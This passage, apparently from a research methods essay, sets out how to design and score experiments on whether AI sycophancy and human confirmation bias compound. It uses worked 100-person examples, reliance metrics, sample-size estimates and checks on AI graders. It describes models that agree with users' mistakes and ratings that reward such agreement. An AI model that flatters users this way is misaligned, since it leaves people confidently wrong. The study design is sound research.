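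Wrong advice must also be common enough to study. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that detected fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but they picked 16 reviews, half of which it had misjudged. Among participants who saw the AI's advice without explanations, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after the advice. If they had treated the advice the same way on a typical set of reviews, however, their accuracy would have risen to about 65%, assuming the AI is right equally often whether the person's first answer is right or wrong. Researchers who add extra errors should reweight their results to match the AI's normal accuracy before drawing conclusions about a product.

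Participants then go at random to one of four conditions: no advice, an impartial adviser, the default model, or a more sycophantic version of it. Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Impartial adviser and no advice | How much the model's information helps |
| Default model and impartial adviser | What the default model's sycophancy costs |
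| More sycophantic and default model | What additional sycophancy costs |
| Default model and no advice | Whether people are better off using the model |

The best impartial adviser is the default model when it isn't given the user's view. Researchers can send it a neutral version of the question and show the participant its reply, so that the adviser has the same knowledge and tone as the default model. In a live chat, a second model could remove the user's opinions from each message before passing it on. It would have to keep the facts, such as a recent normal stress test, or the adviser would lack relevant information.

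The group without advice should have as much time to think as the others. If most people would otherwise search the internet, another group should do that, as in the medical experiment, because people can do better with a model than on their own but still worse than with a search engine.

The study also has to compare readers with different degrees of confirmation bias. Researchers could measure this bias beforehand by giving participants fixed advice on unrelated questions, half of it agreeing with them and half disagreeing. They would then calculate how much more participants shift their views after agreement, and how much less after disagreement, than an unbiased reader would. But people who score high may also differ in other ways, such as knowledge or interest in the topic. To avoid this problem, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to defend their first answer in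 writing and the other half to list reasons it might be wrong. The fixed-advice test can then check whether the task changed how people treat objections.

The questions can also induce bias. Pavlyk's *The "Double Bias" in Human-AI Interaction* proposes using logic problems in which a conclusion's validity conflicts with what people believe. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is an invalid argument with a true conclusion, and people tend to accept such arguments. Participants will discuss their reasoning with either a highly sycophantic Gemini model or one that challenges errors. The study is a pilot with no results yet, and its 20 to 24 participants will be enough to observe how conversations go but too few to estimate how the biases combine. Adding problems in which logic and belief agree would show how much of the error comes from belief.

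The conversation should last several rounds, and researchers should record the participant's belief and confidence after each one, as in the number puzzle by Batista and Griffiths. To test for a feedback loop, they can replace one of the model's answers with the impartial adviser's answer for a random half of participants. If those participants then ask less slanted questions and get less slanted replies than the other participants, the model's original answer was helping to sustain the feedback loop.

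### What to measure

Before the experiment, experts should list the facts and arguments against each possible answer. The list must be the same for every model, or a model could score well by raising many trivial objections. For each conversation, evaluators can then calculate a raise rate (the share of listed items that the model mentions), an uptake rate (the share of mentioned items that the reader takes into account) and a survival rate (the product of the two).

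The raise rate depends partly on the user, who may ask about one item or steer the model away from another. Researchers should therefore also score the model's first replies to standard messages, as Conlon and Schwardmann did in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

Uptake is harder to measure. Researchers can ask people afterwards which points counted against their view, but some will tick a point because it sounds sensible. Deleting one item at random from some replies is a more reliable check. If people who read about the pain on the stairs end up no less sure of reflux than people whose reply omitted it, the item had no effect, even if they say it did. The group without advice provides another check, because some of its members will think of the same items on their own.

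The evaluation should report the correction rate, which is the share of people with a wrong initial answer whose final answer is right, and the damage rate, which is the share with a right initial answer whose final answer is wrong. It should compare each rate with the same rate in the group that received no advice.

The remaining measure is confidence among people who end up wrong. Its average can mislead, because a good adviser changes who is in that group. Suppose ten people are wrong and 60% sure, and ten others are wrong and 90% sure. If an adviser corrects the ten who were 60% sure, average confidence among those still wrong rises from 75% to 90%, although nobody has become surer of a mistake. The evaluation should therefore also report the share of all participants who end up both wrong and at least 90% sure, which stays the same in this example.

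### One hundred people

Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 60 are right at first. An impartial model is 80% accurate for everyone, so it contradicts 32 of the 40 who are wrong and 12 of the 60 who are right. Half of the people it contradicts change their answer, and nobody changes an answer the model agrees with. Sixteen people are corrected and six are misled, so 70 people end up right.

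Now let the model contradict people half as often, let readers revise half as often, or both:

| | People who switch to the right answer | People who switch to the wrong answer | Right at the end | Gain over no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 0 | 60 | – |
| Impartial model, open readers | 16 | 6 | 70 | 10 |
| Sycophantic model, open readers | 8 | 3 | 65 | 5 |
| Impartial model, stubborn readers | 8 | 3 | 65 | 5 |
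| Sycophantic model, stubborn readers | 4 | 1.5 | 62.5 | 2.5 |

Each bias halves the gain from advice. The correction rate falls from 40% to 20% with one bias and 10% with both, while the damage rate falls from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%. Even with both biases, people do better than they would without advice.

A short formula gives all of these results. Let p be the share of people who are right at first, a the impartial model's accuracy, k the share of its contradictions that the model still makes, and r the share of contradicted people who revise. Then:

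share right at the end = p + k × r × (a − p)

With both biases, final accuracy is 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.625. Sycophancy helps when a − p is negative, because contradictions then lower accuracy on average. For example, if people are right 90% of the time and the model 80%, open readers end up right 85% of the time with the impartial model and 87.5% with the sycophantic one.

This assumes that when the model contradicts people, they are equally likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. With the model's help, such readers can never beat both their own unaided accuracy and the model's. The people who classified birds did beat both, so they must sometimes have been able to tell when the model was wrong.

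Accuracy understates how much more often a sycophantic model confirms people's mistakes. Of the 40 people who start wrong, the impartial model agrees with 8 and the sycophantic model agrees with 24, but only five fewer people end up right with the sycophantic model. If confirmation makes people surer, the difference will show up mainly in the number who are confidently wrong.

### Existing measures of reliance

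Researchers already measure whether people follow AI advice when they should, but they don't agree on the terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, lists schemes that describe someone who starts with a wrong answer and then follows correct advice as showing "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance".

Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates:

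relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people correct after correct advice / wrong first answers that receive correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers that people keep after wrong advice / right first answers that receive wrong advice

In their experiment, adding explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed. People accepted more good advice without accepting noticeably more bad advice. A single acceptance rate would not have shown this.

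Neither rate can detect sycophancy, because both leave out cases in which the AI agrees with the person. In the example, open readers score 50% on each rate with the impartial model and 50% on each with the sycophantic one, although the correction rate has halved. With stubborn readers, relative AI reliance drops to 25% and relative self-reliance rises to 75%. The two rates therefore describe the reader, and an evaluation of the pair must add how often the model contradicts people. On a two-answer question where nobody changes after agreement:

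correction rate = share of initially wrong people the model contradicts × relative AI reliance

damage rate = share of initially right people the model contradicts × (1 − relative self-reliance)

A decision-theoretic approach evaluates reliance by the consequences of mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. It compares actual readers with an ideal reader who has the same information and always makes the best choice between the two answers. It divides the gap between their performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

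Suppose that in the 100-person example, a perfect reader could tell from the details of each case which answer was right:

| People right at the end | Impartial model | Sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 92 | 76 |
| Best reader who follows half of the contradictions | 82 | 71 |
| Actual open readers | 70 | 65 |
| Reliance loss | 10 | 5 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 6 |

The sycophantic model seems to reduce both losses because it gives even a perfect reader fewer chances to correct a mistake. Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the most that a perfect reader could gain over always trusting the better single source. That source is the AI in both conditions, and its answers are right for 80 people in one and 70 in the other. A perfect reader could be right for 12 more people than the impartial model and 6 more than the sycophantic one. After the division, each loss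 is the same for both models.

The framework judges readers relative to the advice they receive, as its designers intended. To judge the reader and model together, researchers should keep the impartial model's benchmark of 92 in every condition. Readers with the sycophantic model then score 27 below it. Of that shortfall, the model's missing contradictions account for 16, reliance loss for 5 and discrimination loss for 6.

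### When the advice depends on the first answer

The weight on advice, which divides how far someone moved by how far the advice was from their first estimate, has a similar flaw. Suppose the pathologist from the earlier example first estimates 40% tumour cells. An impartial AI would say 60%, and she would move halfway, to 50%. A sycophantic AI would shift its answer towards hers, to 50%, and she would again move halfway, to 45%. Her weight on advice is 0.5 both times, even though the sycophantic AI would have moved her 5 percentage points and the impartial one 10.

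The measure can also make a reader look more dependent than she is. If she adopts the shaded advice completely, her weight is 1, but she ends at 50%, the same place she would have reached by giving the impartial AI's advice a weight of 0.5.

Real advice depends on people's first answers. In the survival tasks by Koyuturk and colleagues, first rankings that scored 0.10 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, were followed by advice that scored about 0.05 higher. Giving advice the same weight would therefore have helped people who started badly less than if the advice had not depended on their first answers.

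The remedy is to measure movement against what the model says without knowing the first answer:

effective weight = (final − initial) / (impartial advice − initial)

In the pathologist's case this is 5/20, or 0.25, which is the share of the distance that the model kept (0.5) times her weight on the advice she saw (0.5). Like the survival rate, it separates the model's part from the reader's.

### How the comparison decides the verdict

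One could conclude from the same results in the 100-person example that the sycophantic model helps open readers, because 65 end up right instead of 60, or that it harms them, because an impartial model would have left 70 right. One could also conclude that people should not take part at all, because the impartial model alone is right 80 times.

Large reviews show the same reversal. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone. A later review of generative AI, which AI agents update automatically, found a gain of 0.53 and a shortfall of 0.35 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). Only 171 of its 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so its two averages come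 from largely different experiments. The earlier review found the same pattern and doesn't have this problem.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital that could let an AI read scans on its own needs to know whether adding a doctor helps. The man with chest pain will make his own decision anyway, so the relevant alternatives for him are a different adviser or no adviser.

The scale matters as much as the control when the question is whether the biases compound, which can mean that they multiply, that they exceed their sum or that they grow over time. The example supports three different answers:

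| Measure | Neither bias | Either bias alone | Both | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra right answers per 100 people | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | The biases partly overlap |
| Share of the full gain that remains | 100% | 50% | 25% | They multiply |
| People advised per extra right answer | 10 | 20 | 40 | They amplify each other |

In the top row, each bias alone reduces the number of right answers by five, and both together reduce it by 7.5, which is less than the sum. In the bottom row, each bias alone adds ten people to the count and both together add thirty, which is more than the sum. Doctors often use the bottom row's measure, the number of patients they must treat to help one. All three descriptions are correct, so researchers should choose the scale before they see the data and publish the counts so that others can use a different scale.

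### Sample size

Testing whether two biases interact takes far more people than testing either one alone. An experiment needs about 1,400 people per group, each answering one question, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 65% correct at the usual 5% significance level. Under the same conditions, it needs about 11,300 people in each of four groups to detect that both biases together lower accuracy by 2.5 points less than the sum of their separate effects. It needs more people because this difference is half as large as the 5-point drop, and because the estimate combines the random error of four groups instead of two.

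Asking each person several questions helps, but not as much as getting the same number of answers from different people. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, ten of them carry about as much information about a group's average as five answers from different people. To allow for a loss of efficiency in their emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues assumed they needed 25% more data than a simple calculation would require, and arrived at a minimum of 2,750 people for eight groups.

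A study needs fewer participants if each one uses every kind of adviser, because each person then serves as their own comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann did this, with three or four decisions per condition. Using a flattering chatbot could change how people treat the next one, but they found no sign of that. The default chatbot moderated decisions by 0.18 standard deviations in the first five tasks and 0.24 in the last five, a difference that chance could explain.

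Even their experiment would probably have been too small to show how the two biases combine. With about 10,000 decisions in the comparison, the estimated effect of the default chatbot on polarisation had a standard error of 0.035. If the researchers had split participants into more and less biased halves, the difference in the chatbot's effect between the halves would have had a standard error of about 0.07. They could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about 0.2 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the chatbot's overall effect. Researchers running a smaller experiment can still estimate the raise rate, the uptake rate and the effect of each bias. They should report the interaction with its interval and not treat a non-significant result as evidence that the biases are independent.

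### People who leave

An adviser that contradicts people may drive some of them away, and those who stay may be unusually patient or open-minded. Dropout was uneven in the number puzzle. Batista and Griffiths had planned to exclude everyone who did not finish, but they instead used a language model to recover partial answers from the chats, which kept more people in the analysis.

Bean and colleagues had less trouble with dropout. Of the 493 people who started their study without finishing it, 392 left before reaching the task. The other 101 were spread fairly evenly, with 25 to 30 leaving each chatbot group and 20 leaving the control group.

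The analysis should count everyone who entered a condition, including those who left early. Suppose 16% of one group leave and 60% of the rest end up right. The share of the whole group who would have ended up right is then between 50%, if everyone who left would have been wrong, and 66%, if they would all have been right. If a conclusion holds across that whole range, dropout can't explain it. The dropout rate is also a result, since real users can leave too.

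### AI graders

Few teams can afford to have people read thousands of conversations, so language models usually do the scoring. Random grading errors make the tested models look more alike. Suppose two models raise 25% and 15% of the objections on a list, and the grader misses one in ten of the objections a model raises and wrongly credits one in ten of those it doesn't. The scores will be 30% and 22%, so the ten-point gap shrinks to eight.

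Grading errors that depend on the model's style are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose two models each raise half of the objections, one bluntly and one gently. If the grader misses 10% of the blunt objections and 30% of the gentle ones, with the same rate of false credits as before, the blunt model will score 50% and the gentle one 40%.

People should therefore check a sample from every condition without knowing which condition each conversation came from. The sample must also be large enough. Koyuturk and colleagues checked a random 10% of the rankings that GPT-5.2 had extracted from their conversations, or about 24 conversations, and saw no systematic errors. Even if all 24 were free of errors, the true error rate could still be about 12%.

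Researchers should also commit to a grader in advance. Batista and Griffiths registered one model to score participants' guesses but then used another, which was cheaper and available through their institution. They disclosed the change, and guesses about a simple number rule are easy to grade, but changing the grader could alter the result when the judgments are subtler.

### Why approval is not accuracy

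User ratings are the easiest measure to collect, but they can rank models in the reverse order of how many people end up right. Suppose each of the 100 people approves of a model if it agrees with their first answer. The impartial model gets 56 approvals, the sycophantic one gets 78, and one that never contradicts anybody gets all 100. Among open readers, however, 70 end up right with the impartial model, 65 with the sycophantic one, and 60 with the one that never contradicts anybody.

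Real users are less predictable than that, and their ratings also reflect tone. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so we don't know how people would have rated the objective persona after seeing it prevent a mistake. An evaluation with known answers can test this by asking participants for ratings after the conversation and again after they learn whether their final answer was right.
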